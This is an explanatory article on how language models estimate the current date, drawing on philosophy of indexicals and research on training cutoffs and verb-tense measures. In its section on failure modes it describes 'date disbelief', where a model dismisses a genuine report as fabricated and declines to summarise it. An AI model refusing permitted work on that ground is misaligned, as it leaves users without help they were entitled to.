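# How language models locate themselves in time and what they take the present date to be

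## What does it mean for a language model to know what time it is?

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from a large body of text that stops at some date, and people then use it for months or years. It has no clock of its own. Suppose somebody sends a model only the question "What year is it?" in March of one year, and again in November of the next. Neither the model nor its input has changed, so it is just as likely to give any particular answer in November as it was in March. An answer that was correct in March would be wrong if the model repeated it in November.

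*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next word. This probability can be written as p(w | c; θ), where w is the next word, c is the text the model has received and θ is the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) fixed by training. The date is not a term in this expression. However capable the model is, the date can affect its output only through c, if somebody writes the date into the text, or through θ, if the developer trains the model again.

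Chatbots can answer the same question differently because the program usually draws each word at random according to these probabilities. Anthropic's *Glossary* warns that Claude models may produce different outputs from identical inputs even with the randomness setting at zero. This variation is unrelated to the actual date, so a model that sometimes answers "2025" and sometimes "2026" keeps up with the date no better than one that always gives the same year.

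A model can give the correct date without knowing it. A model that always answers "2026" is right for a whole year, but its answer, like the time on a stopped clock, doesn't depend on the actual time. It is reasonable to say that a model knows the date only if its answer would have been different had the date been different. In the bare case, no model meets that condition.

### What comes from training and what comes from use

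As Jurafsky and Martin describe it, a language model is first pre-trained on billions of words of text, mostly from the web. It predicts each word from the ones before it, and each wrong guess leads to a small adjustment of its weights. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions. In an early example they reproduce, a model asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old responded only with another request, to explain gravity to a six-year-old. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), also known as instruction tuning, corrects this by training the model to imitate good answers to example prompts. Further rounds of training usually follow. A model's training cutoff is the latest date covered by its training text, as reported by its developer.

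A model's weights don't change after training, so anything new has to reach it through its context, which is all the text it receives when it produces an answer. The context usually opens with a system prompt, a set of instructions from the developer or provider, followed by the conversation. It may also include text returned by tools, which are other programs (such as a search engine, calendar or clock) that the model can call by generating a command. Retrieval means fetching documents relevant to a question and adding them to the context before the model answers.

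None of this changes the weights. Jurafsky and Martin note that whatever the model picks up during a conversation is lost when the conversation ends. So a model given the date today will need it again tomorrow.

The bare case can also arise in practice. *System prompts* explains that Claude's website and mobile apps supply the current date in a system prompt at the start of every conversation. Those prompts do not apply to Anthropic's API, through which programmers connect their own software to the model. A programmer who forgets to add the date may well recreate the March-and-November case without noticing.

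### Three dates that are easy to confuse

A single answer from a chatbot can involve the day someone wrote a training document, the day the whole collection of training text (the corpus) ends, and the day a user asks the question. For one recent model, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the corpus ends in January 2026, the release came on 9 June 2026, and the company will not retire the model before 9 June 2027. If the corpus includes a newspaper article from 2009, the word "today" in that article means a day in 2009, not January 2026 or the day in 2027 when someone asks the model about the article.

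Developers of software that finds dates in text have long had to deal with this problem. *Multilingual Normalization of Temporal Expressions with Masked Language Models* (2022) gives the standard treatment. The software needs an anchor, which may be the document's creation date. If the anchor is 1 May 2022, "yesterday" becomes 30 April 2022. Without an anchor, the software can only store a placeholder, roughly "the day before an undefined day", until it gets more information.

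Pre-training combines documents written at many different times, usually without tying each one to its publication date. *Temporal Blind Spots in Large Language Models* (2024) suggests that models may therefore learn to disregard phrases like "2 years ago", which are useful only to a reader who knows when the document appeared, and to match explicit dates instead. This explanation is a conjecture, but it fits the paper's measurements. The models it tested did up to 35% worse when a question used an expression like "4 years ago" than when it named the date. Those models are now old, so the figure should not be applied to current ones. But the training text still uses "today" to refer to thousands of different dates, and except in novels set in the future, none of them is a day on which anyone will use the model.

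Models do seem prone to mistaking the end of their training data for the present, which is a more plausible error than mistaking 2009 for the present. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) found that the year a model states after fine-tuning is within about a year of the end of its training data. Models also can't reliably report when their training data end. When asked for its training cutoff in *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025), Grok-4 gave November 2023, a year earlier than the date its developer, xAI, declares. On particular topics, a model's knowledge may also end before the declared date.

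### Dated beliefs and beliefs about now

Philosophers use the term "indexical" for a word such as "I", "here" or "today", whose reference depends on who uses it, where and when. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals* sets out David Kaplan's distinction between two kinds of meaning that an indexical has. Its character is the fixed rule that any competent speaker learns, such as that "tomorrow" refers to the day after the day of speaking, even if the speaker has a different day in mind. Its content is what the rule gives on a particular occasion, for instance 7 May. A language model can learn the character of "tomorrow" from text, since the rule is the same in every document. To work out the content, it also needs the day of speaking, which the bare case leaves out.

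The same gap exists in belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) retells a well-known example from the philosopher John Perry. A professor wants to be on time for a department meeting and believes, correctly, that it begins at noon. At noon he is sitting motionless in his office. He suddenly gets up and goes because he has come to believe that the meeting begins now, though he has learned nothing new about the schedule.

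"The meeting is at noon on 6 May" is a dated belief. If it is true, it is true before, during and after the meeting, so a person or a machine can store it once and never update it. "It is noon now" is a de nunc belief, a belief about what time it is, and it goes out of date almost as soon as anyone forms it. Perry and others have argued that no number of dated beliefs can add up to a de nunc one. Even if they are wrong, the difference matters in practice. Training works very well for dated beliefs, but it cannot give a model a de nunc belief that will still be true when somebody uses the model, because the weights stay fixed as time passes.

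The distinction holds whether or not language models have beliefs in the full sense. It requires only that some state of the system shapes what it writes and does, as the professor's belief shapes whether he stays in his chair. It also affects how to read the research. *TIME* (2026), a paper on time-aware reasoning, observes that earlier work mostly treats time as content, meaning dated facts, the order of events, and knowledge that changes over the years. A model could do very well on all of that, and correctly name the holder of some office for every year since 1900, without any information about what year it is now.

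### Four ways of getting the time wrong

The most obvious failure is stating the wrong date. A model may put last year's date on a cover letter, or give an age that is a year too low for a relative born in 1950. In these cases the model lacks a de nunc belief, a belief about what time it is now, and putting the date in the context generally makes up for it. This fix may be shallow, though. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that a date in the prompt readily changes the year a model states but hardly moves the year at which its verbs switch from the past tense to the present or future. The two years also depend on different mechanisms, so "the year the model takes it to be" may not be one thing with one cause.

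A model can also present an outdated fact as current. Pęzik and colleagues indirectly asked Meta's Llama 3.1 70B-Instruct whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed any intervention. The model relied on older, less protective American workplace standards and did not indicate that its information might be out of date, although the European Union had made that level its limit in February 2024. The researchers estimate that the model's training text ends around October 2023, so it could not have recalled the new limit, and the most it could have done was warn that such limits change. Having the right date in the context would have helped only if the model had inferred from it that its knowledge was old. In other cases, the training text includes the newer fact but the model still answers from the older one, which needs a different explanation.

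Chatbots also give outdated answers to non-specialist questions. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff scored the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Many were accurate, but some presented outdated information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. An outdated figure can harm people when it determines what they are entitled to.

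Misjudging elapsed time is harder to see from a single question, because it concerns the gap between two points in a conversation or task. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) opens with a user who books a medical check-up for 6 May through a chatbot, then returns to the same conversation on 5 June to ask how she should plan her evening. The notes from the booking say to fast before the check-up and rest early, which was good advice for the evening of 5 May but is useless a month after the appointment.

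In one set-up, the researchers kept the wording of the conversation identical on every test date and gave the models a clock tool. As in the March-and-November case, the text alone could not reveal the date, but here the models could look it up. They reliably called the clock, and some noted in their reasoning that the appointment had passed, yet many still told the user to prepare for it. In these cases the models had the date but failed to apply it to the dated record. The error disappeared when the researchers added a note stating that the appointment date had passed.

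Such help does not always work. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) compares models' decisions about when to use a tool with what people would want after a given amount of time. Adding a remark such as "2 minutes passed" to each message brought most models no closer to human judgement, and the few that improved did so by at most 1 to 4%. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a model told that two minutes have passed must still work out whether that is long enough to matter, whereas the note about the check-up already supplied the equivalent conclusion.

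Finally, a model may receive the true date but treat it, or the evidence for it, as false, hypothetical or fictional. This is called date disbelief. For example, a user pastes in a report of yesterday's election, and the model replies that the election has not taken place and the report must be a fabrication. It may then decline to summarise the report. This is close to the reverse of the bare case, because the model has the information but does not act on it. Repeating the date may not help if the model gives it too little weight against what training has made probable.

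## Why can dated facts alone not tell anyone what time it is now?

The professor who nearly misses his meeting already knows everything he could have read in a calendar. The case for treating beliefs about the present as a separate kind rests largely on this example and a few like it. The case needs a detailed account because people naturally think at first that more careful wording would solve the problem.

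Perry points out in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979) that the professor's belief that the meeting starts at noon cannot explain why he gets up, since he already held it while he sat still. Only his new belief, that the meeting starts now, explains it.

A named time cannot fully replace "now" when we explain why someone acted. In Perry's example, a professor gets up to go to a meeting. "He got up because he believed that the meeting starts at noon" sounds like an explanation only because we assume he also believed it was noon. If he thought it was 5 p.m., the same belief would not normally lead him to get up. To complete the explanation, we have to add "and he believed that it was now noon", which brings back the word that the named time was supposed to replace.

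A more exact date for the meeting does not help the professor, since he may not know that today is that date. A description of the time does not help either. He might have known for years that meetings begin when the tower clock strikes twelve, and fail to notice that it is striking. For any name or description d of the time, a professor could believe that the meeting starts at d without believing that it is now d, and so stay where he is.

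Perry argues that a belief can be right even when the concept the believer has in mind is wrong. This answers a defender of dated beliefs who concedes that no single phrase always replaces "now" but says that on each occasion the believer has some concept in mind that fits the time. In Perry's example, a shopper thinks of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store, having forgotten that he shaved and went to a different shop. He is right that he is making a mess, but it is false that the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway is making one. The same can happen with times. If the professor has lost a day and thinks it is Tuesday, "the meeting starts now" may be true even though "the meeting starts at noon on Tuesday" is false.

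A more technical proposal is that people can believe things that are true at some times and false at others. "Elizabeth is Queen of England" was true in 1960 and not in 1940, so perhaps the professor believes something of this kind, namely that his meeting starts now. Perry replies with a version of the example in which the professor is doing research on indexicals and has written "My meeting starts now" on the board. For hours he has believed that this sentence is true at noon. When noon comes, that belief still gives him no reason to move. He would also have to believe that the time at which the sentence is true is now.

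One could also say that at noon the professor grasps a proposition that nobody can express at any other time. Perry admits that he has no conclusive argument against such propositions, but he does not want to accept private or momentary facts if he can explain the cases without them.

Two people can accept the same facts and still disagree about where they are or what time it is. Perry imagines two lost campers who trust the same guidebook but disagree about where they are. They would mark the same sentences from the book as true, so those sentences leave out what they disagree about. Similarly, two passengers on a platform with the same timetable can disagree about what time it is, with one sure that the train has gone and the other that it is due.

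### Relief

The professor's belief makes him act, but an older example suggests that "now" matters even when no action follows. In *Thank Goodness That's Over* (1959), Prior mostly argues with the philosopher N. L. Wilson, who wanted to state facts with tenseless verbs and dates. At the end, Prior considers somebody who says "Thank goodness that's over!" He points out that this person is not thanking goodness that the thing ends on Friday, 15 June 1954, even if that is the day of speaking. Anyone with a diary could have known the date weeks before, when dread was the fitting attitude. Nor is the person relieved that the ending is simultaneous with the remark, since, as Prior asks, "Why should anyone thank goodness for that?"

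Prior admits in the same passage that half the time he has forgotten the date. His dated sentence also gives the wrong day of the week, since 15 June 1954 was a Tuesday. If he had said it that day, it would have been false, but his relief would still have made sense.

Lewis (1979) gives an example in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*. As he writes, he knows that by next Wednesday evening he will have finished with graduate admissions for the year, and that he will sit by the fire and be content. He will be pleased about where he is in time, which is after admissions. The fact that admissions take place at certain times and not at others can't be what pleases him, since it is equally true while he is still reading the folders.

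Many philosophers have taken Prior to argue that if relief is about an event's being past, then being past must be a real feature of events and not just a relation between dates. Maclaurin and Dyke (2002), in *'Thank goodness that's over'*, regard this as a significant challenge to the view that reality contains no tensed facts. La Vine, in *Prior's thank-goodness argument reconsidered*, counts Prior's paper among his most misunderstood, and de Ponte, in *Demystifying the Myth*, finds no claim in it about what exists. The point about belief holds whoever is right. Even if the world contains only events at dates, a person who feels relief must believe that the event is over now, and no dated belief is equivalent to that one.

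### What changes when the professor looks at the clock

If the professor learns nothing new about the schedule, an account of belief has to explain what does change. The usual starting point is the distinction between an indexical's character, or fixed rule, and its content on a given occasion. According to *Demonstratives* (Kaplan, 1977), the content of "now" is the time of speaking, with no description attached. So "The meeting starts at noon" and "The meeting starts now", both spoken at noon, have the same content, which is that the meeting starts at that particular time. They differ in character, because the content of "The meeting starts now" changes with the moment of speaking, while the content of "The meeting starts at noon" stays the same all day.

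Kaplan notes in a footnote that recorded messages are a complication. When an answering machine plays "I am not here now", the listener should take "now" to mean the time of playback, not the time of recording. Kaplan reports Keith Donnellan's suggestion that if sound travelled very slowly, a language might have two words for "now", one for the time of speaking and one for the time of hearing.

Perry carries the distinction over from words to minds by separating what a person believes from the state in which the person believes it. All day the professor has the same belief about noon, that the meeting starts then. But he passes from a state he would express as "the meeting will begin" to "the meeting is beginning" and then to "the meeting has begun", and the fitting responses are, in Perry's words, "preparation, movement, apology". The state explains what people do. All the responsible professors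 who have ever said "The department meeting is starting now" have no single belief in common, since each is thinking of a different time. Yet they share a state, and because of it those down the hall go to the meeting, those across campus curse, and those on leave smile.

As time passes, people ordinarily shift from one belief state to another without noticing, and this lets them keep the same beliefs. Someone who is unaware that time has passed does not make this shift. Perry's example is Rip Van Winkle, who wakes after twenty years in the same belief states he fell asleep in. He thinks he is a young man, which was true twenty years ago but no longer is. His dated beliefs are still as true as they were then.

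Lewis keeps the account of belief states and changes the account of what is believed. He started from the view that believing something means narrowing down which possible world, or complete way for things to be, one lives in. He describes an insomniac who knows what kind of world he lives in, and knows that he spends the night of 13–14 February 1978 lying awake. At 3:49 a.m. the man still wonders what time it is. No further fact about the world would help him, because he is not missing any. He fails to ascribe to himself the property of being at 3:49. (Strictly, Lewis says, a momentary slice of the man fails to do this, since the man as a whole is at many times.) Lewis proposes that all belief consists in ascribing properties to oneself. Believing an ordinary fact is ascribing to oneself the property of living in a world where that fact holds.

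Centred worlds give another way to state the same proposal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a centred world as a possible world together with a time and an individual in it. Suppose the professor has lost both the timetable and his watch. For all he knows, the meeting starts at noon (world w) or at 1 p.m. (world v), and the time now is 11 a.m., noon or 1 p.m. The individual is always the professor, so the two worlds and three times make six centred worlds. The table shows what he ought to do in each.

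| Time | World w: meeting at noon | World v: meeting at 1 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 11 a.m. | prepare | prepare |
| Noon | go | prepare |
| 1 p.m. | apologise | go |

A dated fact can rule out a column, but only information about the present can rule out a row. Suppose he gives each of the six centred worlds a probability of 1/6. The meeting is starting now in two of them, so he gives that a probability of 1/3. He then finds the timetable, which rules out v and leaves three centred worlds. The meeting is starting now in one of them, so the probability is still 1/3. He has learned exactly when the meeting is but is no closer to knowing whether to go. If he had seen a clock showing noon instead, the probability would have risen to 1/2, and with both the clock and the timetable it would be 1. With unequal starting probabilities, the timetable could shift the probability up or down, but it would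 still leave all three rows open.

Lewis thinks the theory of rational choice can accommodate this almost unchanged, by using centred worlds in place of worlds. How the probabilities should change as time passes is a separate question.

Lewis also thinks that Perry's scheme works as well as his own but is more complicated than necessary. For Perry, the professor comes to believe the same thing about noon in a new way, while for Lewis he gains a new belief. Their disagreement hardly affects the question of dated facts, because on either account the professor could know the whole schedule by heart and still lack what gets him out of his chair.

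### Is "now" special, or just one more name?

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's *The Inessential Indexical* (2013) argues that the entire topic is an illusion. Philosophers have known since Gottlob Frege that two names for one thing are not always interchangeable when we explain what somebody does. In an example from Morgan's *Islands of Perspectival Thought* (2023), someone wants to send a missile to Hesperus and knows how to send one to Phosphorus, but does nothing because they don't know that Hesperus is Phosphorus (both are Venus). On the sceptics' view, the professor is in the same position. He thinks of one time as both "noon" and "now", and hasn't realised that they are the same. If the Hesperus case doesn't require a new theory of belief, his doesn't either. Cappelen and Dever discuss the department meeting in a section called "Some Irrelevant Cases". Ruth Millikan and Ofra Magidor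 have made similar arguments.

They have a point, because the argument against dates and descriptions relied on the step "he would also have to believe that it is now noon", which looks just like "he would also have to believe that Clark Kent is Superman". If the argument were only that substitution fails, it would show nothing special about "now".

De Ponte, drawing on a later book of Perry's, offers two replies. One is that the sceptics confuse truth with informativeness. Perry never held that replacing "I" or "now" with a name makes a true sentence false, only that it changes what a hearer can learn from the sentence and what the sentence explains. This is a fair correction, but it doesn't settle much, since names also differ in what a hearer can learn from them.

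Her other reply is better. Names can lead someone to believe one thing in two ways, as the professor does. But people can also believe different things in the same way, and names don't produce those cases. Perry's example is a madman called Heimson who thinks "I am Hume". He is in the same state as David Hume was when Hume thought this, but Hume was right and Heimson is wrong. This happens constantly with times. "It's New Year's Eve" is true on one day a year, and a person who thinks it again the next morning has gone from right to wrong without changing their mind.

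That difference shows that "now" is not just another name. Once I have learned that Hesperus is Phosphorus, I can write it in a book, and neither I nor any reader has to discover it again. If the professor writes down "it is now noon", the sentence is false a minute later. Someone who doesn't know that Hesperus is Phosphorus only needs to learn a lasting fact, but no lasting fact is enough for the professor to know that it is now noon.

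### Acting at one time rather than another

The sceptics' second argument is that some actions need no indexical thought. Their examples concern "I". Herman believes that Nora is in danger and that she will be safe if the door is closed. He wants her not to be hurt, so he closes the door. None of these thoughts is about Herman himself. In Magidor's version, a woman intends that Oxfam receive a donation and finds herself feeling in her pocket for a banknote. She need not form a further intention about herself, just as someone making a fist need not intend anything about the muscles of the forearm.

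Morgan, in *Temporal indexicals are essential* (2019), is willing to grant all this for "I" but argues that it fails for "now". He adapts José Luis Bermúdez's argument about the first person. Beliefs and desires don't fully explain an action if someone could have all of them and still not act. If none of them involves thinking of the present as "now", someone could have them all, also believe that now is not the time in question, and so not act. Beliefs and desires of this kind therefore can't fully explain the action.

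The ways of resisting the argument for "I" do not work for time. Millikan suggested that each of us has an inner name for ourselves, which refers as any name does but is linked to action, so that wanting its bearer to run tends to make us run. Morgan asks what the counterpart for time would be. If we use the same inner word at 3 p.m. and at 8 p.m., it has to refer to 3 p.m. on the first occasion and 8 p.m. on the second, which makes it an indexical. If each moment has a new name, nobody can have a standing disposition to act on it, and it is a mystery how each name attaches to its moment.

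Herman's selfless desire has no useful counterpart for time either. Someone who wants at 3 p.m. to be at a meeting at 4 p.m. does not therefore go to a meeting at 3, and wanting to attend a meeting at some time or other does not settle when to set off. Peter Ludlow, whom Morgan quotes in the later paper, noticed that the example about Nora depends on the present anyway, since Herman believes that she is in danger now and will be safe if the door is closed now.

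The later paper explains why the two words should differ. Suppose Morgan does a physiotherapy exercise at 12.03. If we ask why he is doing it and other people are not, it is enough to answer that the intention was his, because intentions do not pass from person to person and his could only lead him to act. If we ask why he is doing it at 12.03 and not ten minutes earlier or later, the fact that he had the intention at 12.03 is not enough, because intentions last and he may have had this one since breakfast. An intention to exercise "at 12.03" does not explain the timing either, unless he knew that it was 12.03. An agent exists at many times and has to act at one of them, but nobody exists as several agents and has to choose which one to act through.

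Morgan argues that delegation does not undermine the contrast. On this view, a person who chooses to have someone else do a thing is already acting, by asking or instructing, and nobody had to select that person as the one who asks. When someone intends at nine to do something at eleven, however, they do not act at nine.

This seems right about the timing of action, but the missing piece may not have to be a thought that contains "now". Morgan considers whether some process below the level of thought could pick the moment, and finds it hard to see how it could without an instruction involving "now". But an instruction to move does not have to mention a time. If it arrives at 12.03 and the body responds immediately, the movement happens at 12.03.

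Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, agrees. He restates his professor example with a woman called Jane, who tells her office-mate Fred that a committee meeting starts at noon. She then glances at her watch, says "The Promotion Committee meeting starts now", and dashes off. Only the second remark lets Fred understand why she is leaving, and Perry says this is all he meant by calling the indexical essential. He never claimed that Jane needs an inner word "now" to have the belief that makes her run. When someone sees a full glass of beer arrive, the perception is about what is there at that moment, but no part of it has to stand for the moment. Romdenh-Romluc (2021), in *Now-thoughts*, likewise holds that an important class of thoughts about the present register what is happening without referring to a time.

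So Perry now defends a claim about what words convey that seems hard to deny. The stronger thesis, that acting requires an indexical in thought, remains open. None of the sceptics' examples counts against an intermediate claim, that to act at the right time an agent must be in some state that changes with the time. A belief that the meeting starts at noon does not change in this way. The state might be a thought, a perception or, for all these arguments show, the running of an internal clock.

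### A perfect encyclopedia

An encyclopedia that correctly dated every event, past and future, to the second would let its owner look up when each department meeting begins and ends, but not whether one is going on now. Lewis says the encyclopedia is none the worse for being "neither signpost nor clock". Similarly, a map that leaves out the railways gives a false picture of the country, but a map without a "you are here" dot does not, and it can be used anywhere.

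Adding more entries would not change this. An entry of a different kind, such as "It is now noon on 6 May", would mislead readers, because by the rule for "now" it would be false for anyone who did not read it at that moment.

The owner is not helpless, though, and Lewis explains why using another of Perry's characters, Rudolf Lingens. Lingens has lost his memory and is wandering in the Stanford library, where he reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the building. Reading alone will never tell him who or where he is, but he can also see what is in front of him. If the books convince him that exactly one person in the world is having that experience, and that this person is Rudolf Lingens, in aisle five on floor six, he can tell who and where he is. Perception had already given him a belief about his own position, and the facts in the books turned it into a more useful one.

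The same is true of time. Someone who sees the sun go dark at midday can find the eclipse in an encyclopedia and read off today's date, as long as only one eclipse in the book fits what she sees. If two fit, she needs to notice something else to tell which date is today's. Before she saw the eclipse, she could not have used the encyclopedia to rule out any date on which she might be reading it, even though it was just as complete then.

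## What year do models take it to be, and where does that come from?

A language model that receives no date still has to write as if it were some particular year. When a user asks what year it is, the model usually gives one, which is its declarative current year. When it completes a sentence about 2024, it has to choose between "there was" and "there will be". The year at which its verbs switch from the past tense to the present or future is its associative current year.

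Van Adrichem and colleagues found that the year a language model says it is and the tense it uses for dated events come from different stages of training. In a person the two would go together, since anyone who thinks it is 2026 will both say so and write "in 2019 there was".

### Reading the year from verb tenses

To find the associative year, the researchers give a model the unfinished sentence "In [year] there" and look at the probability of each possible next word. They add up the probabilities of "was" and "were" for the past, and of "is", "are" and "will" for the present and future. They repeat this for every year in a range such as 1950 to 2050. The associative current year is the first year y for which

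P(past | y) < P(present or future | y).

Present and future are counted together because English often uses one form for both. "In 2025 there is" might describe the present or introduce an election planned for later.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gives the past forms a probability of 70% for 2021, 50% for 2022 and 35% for 2023, and the present and future forms 22%, 43% and 58%. Its associative year is 2023, the first year for which the present and future forms are more likely than the past forms. The model would still write "was" or "were" about 2023 35% of the time, so the associative year is only one point in a gradual change.

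The researchers tried this on 13 open base models with 1 billion to 20 billion weights, whose training text ends between September 2020 and December 2023. The associative year was on average 0.85 years from the training cutoff. It matched the cutoff year in four models, was one or two years early in eight, and was a year late in one. The five verb forms made up over 90% of the probability in every model, so the test leaves out little of what the models predict.

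A finer version of the test adds a month ("In [year] [month] there") and lowers the average error to 0.75 years. Without one model, OLMo2-7B, the average would be under five months. That model switches tense at January 2029, five years after its training text ends, whereas the yearly test puts it at 2024. The gap between the two results suggests that OLMo2-7B has no single, settled estimate of the present date.

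Other wordings gave similar results, including odd ones such as "In the magic show in [year], there magically". When the verb came before the year, as in "The party was fun in [year]", the past and present versions both became more probable as the year approached the training cutoff, then dropped sharply at the cutoff. This probably reflects the scarcity of text about later years more than a change of tense.

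### How a corpus with no single present produces one

A model's tenses switch at a particular year, even though people wrote its training text at many different times. Van Adrichem and colleagues could look for the reason in the text itself, because Ai2, the American non-profit institute that develops the OLMo models, publishes its training data. Ai2 pre-trains OLMo2 in two stages, first on a large general collection of web pages and then on a smaller, more carefully chosen one.

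The researchers built two simple tables of counts from samples of each stage. One counts how often each verb form directly follows "In [year] there", and the other counts how often a year and a verb form appear in the same sentence. They then applied the definition of the associative year to each table as if it were a model.

| | After stage 1 | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 2021 | 2023 |
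| OLMo2-7B | 2022 | 2024 |
| Counts of the exact phrase | 2020 | 2024 |
| Counts within a sentence | 2017 | 2023 |

The models' associative year stayed within a narrow range during each stage. When the text changed, the year moved in the same direction as the counts. This is direct evidence that the year comes from the corpus, though it covers only one family of models and one change of data.

This could happen because writers use the tense that is right on the day they write. Most sentences about 2015 were written after it, so most of them use "was". Sentences about the last year in the corpus were mostly written during or before that year, because the corpus ends before people have had much time to look back on it. The switch falls at the first year for which sentences written afterward no longer outnumber the rest.

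This would also explain why the associative year tends to come early. A corpus that ends in December 2023 might contain 60 past-tense sentences about 2022 and 40 in the present or future, so the tenses switch at 2023. If the corpus included much less text from 2023, half of those past-tense sentences might be missing. The 40 present and future sentences would then outnumber the remaining 30, and the switch would move to 2022, although the newest document would still date from December 2023.

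### When does the training text end?

The developer's training cutoff is only a rough guide to what a model has read. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, introduced the effective cutoff, the date a model's knowledge of a given source or topic actually reaches. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and looked for the month whose versions each model found easiest to predict.

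Their measure was perplexity. For a text of N words it is

exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) ),

which is low when the model gives high probability to each word that actually comes next. (Models in fact work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) If a model has mostly read the 2019 version of an article, that version will usually have a lower perplexity than the 2023 one.

RedPajama, an open model from 2023, was trained on data that included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, yet its perplexity was lowest on Wikipedia versions from around the middle of 2019. Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found that over 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023.

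This is partly because new crawls contain old pages. Developers get much of their text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and a crawl from 2023 often includes many versions of Wikipedia articles going back as far as 2016. Developers' filters for repeated text also miss near copies. In the data for one of the Falcon models, the researchers found two copies of the article on the Qing dynasty that differ only in their reference numbers. Older versions of an article can therefore appear many times, while the official, up-to-date copy usually appears once.

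The text itself usually doesn't show which version is newer, either. In the Wikipedia snapshots used for *Temporal Preference Optimization for Unsupervised Retrieval* (2026), fewer than 2.5% of documents mentioned the year of the snapshot.

Developers can give the newest version of a text more weight by repeating it. The Pile, a corpus from 2020, contains the March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, and models trained on it have a sharp minimum in perplexity at that month. Cheng and colleagues found that a model trained without the repeats had an earlier effective cutoff, because older copies from the web counted for more.

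These findings change how to interpret one of the main comparisons by van Adrichem and colleagues, who report that the perplexity method misses the training cutoff by 2.71 years on average, compared with 0.85 for verb tense. The perplexity method estimates how recent a model's Wikipedia data is. For the five models trained on the Pile, it gives March 2020, which is exactly the date of the Pile's Wikipedia copy but counts as a six-month error against a cutoff of September 2020. Verb tense is clearly the better guide to the developer's cutoff date, but that doesn't make it the better guide to what a model knows.

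Cheng and colleagues could check their explanation only for models whose developers had published the training data. They also analysed some closed models but could not verify those results in the same way, according to Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025).

### Testing closed models with dated questions

Researchers can test a closed model by asking it about events. Pęzik and colleagues built LLMLagBench from 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 that nobody could reliably have answered in advance, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 2, and an algorithm searched for dates when the average score changed abruptly.

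They found that many models have more than one such date. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Google's Gemma 3 27B had a similar pattern. The table compares the dates for four models.

| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
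| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the partial cutoffs may correspond to separate phases of training, with a broad body of text up to early 2023 and thinner additions later. This is plausible, but 13 of the 35 models, from nine developers, have a drop in February 2023. A shared cause seems more likely than nine similar training schedules. The developers may have relied on the same web data, or the questions may have become harder at about that point.

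Refusals also complicate the results. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 95% of the questions about events after December 2024. A model that has learned to decline questions about events after its official cutoff would show a drop at that date even if it had read later text.

In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem by making models choose one of four answers. Their 9,000 questions cover financial facts that became public between January 2023 and September 2026. For each model, they fit a curve in which accuracy starts high, declines and then stays low, and they record the month when it reaches the low level. They find such a month for nine of the ten models in their main test.

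The decline can take months. Claude Haiku 5.5's performance began to fall in October 2025 and reached its lowest level in June 2026, the last month that Anthropic says the model's training data covers. The date also varied by topic, from March 2026 for questions about overall market movements to August for questions about the economy and public policy.

OpenAI's models, by contrast, appeared to have some knowledge of events after their stated cutoffs. OpenAI gives 16 February 2026 as the knowledge cutoff of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model's accuracy did not reach its low level until June. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) likewise warns that a model's knowledge may extend a few months past its stated cutoff, and treats the release date as the only firm upper limit.

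Anthropic acknowledges the thin coverage of the last months by publishing two dates for each model. It says it trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on public information up to July 2025, but the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable only up to January 2025. In the newer figures in Anthropic's *models overview*, the gap between the two dates is five months for two of the listed models and zero for the third. Anthropic does not explain the gap, but one likely reason is that most of the text about the latest months has not been written when developers collect their data, because people keep writing about a month for years after it ends.

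### The year a model states

Pre-training gives a model a fairly definite associative year but no definite answer to "What year is it?" Van Adrichem and colleagues tested two OLMo2 models with ten versions of the question, each worded as text for a base model to continue, such as "Today, the year is". After the first stage of pre-training, the two models' answers averaged 2015 and 2016. After the second stage, they averaged 2011 and 2016, and the smaller model's answers had a standard deviation of 15 years across wordings. The models assigned a probability of only about 5% to the year they answered.

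Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers changed this. Both models now stated 2023 whenever they named a year, with an average probability of 60% for the smaller model and 53% for the larger. Their pre-training data ends in 2023, which is also the most common year in the fine-tuning examples. Later rounds of training hardly changed the answer.

SFT could have this effect because it teaches a model to answer questions, or because the example answers contain years. To separate the two explanations, the researchers repeated the fine-tuning of OLMo2-1B with altered data. In one run they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, which left 76% of the data. The resulting model still answered consistently, but it gave 2021, with a probability of 19%. When fine-tuned the same way on the original data, the model gave 2023 with a probability of 48%.

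In each of eight other runs, they shifted the years in the data by a fixed amount, ranging from 35 years back to 200 years forward. Seven of the eight models gave exactly the shifted year as the present one, and the other was one year off. A model whose examples had all moved forward by 200 years gave the year as 2223.

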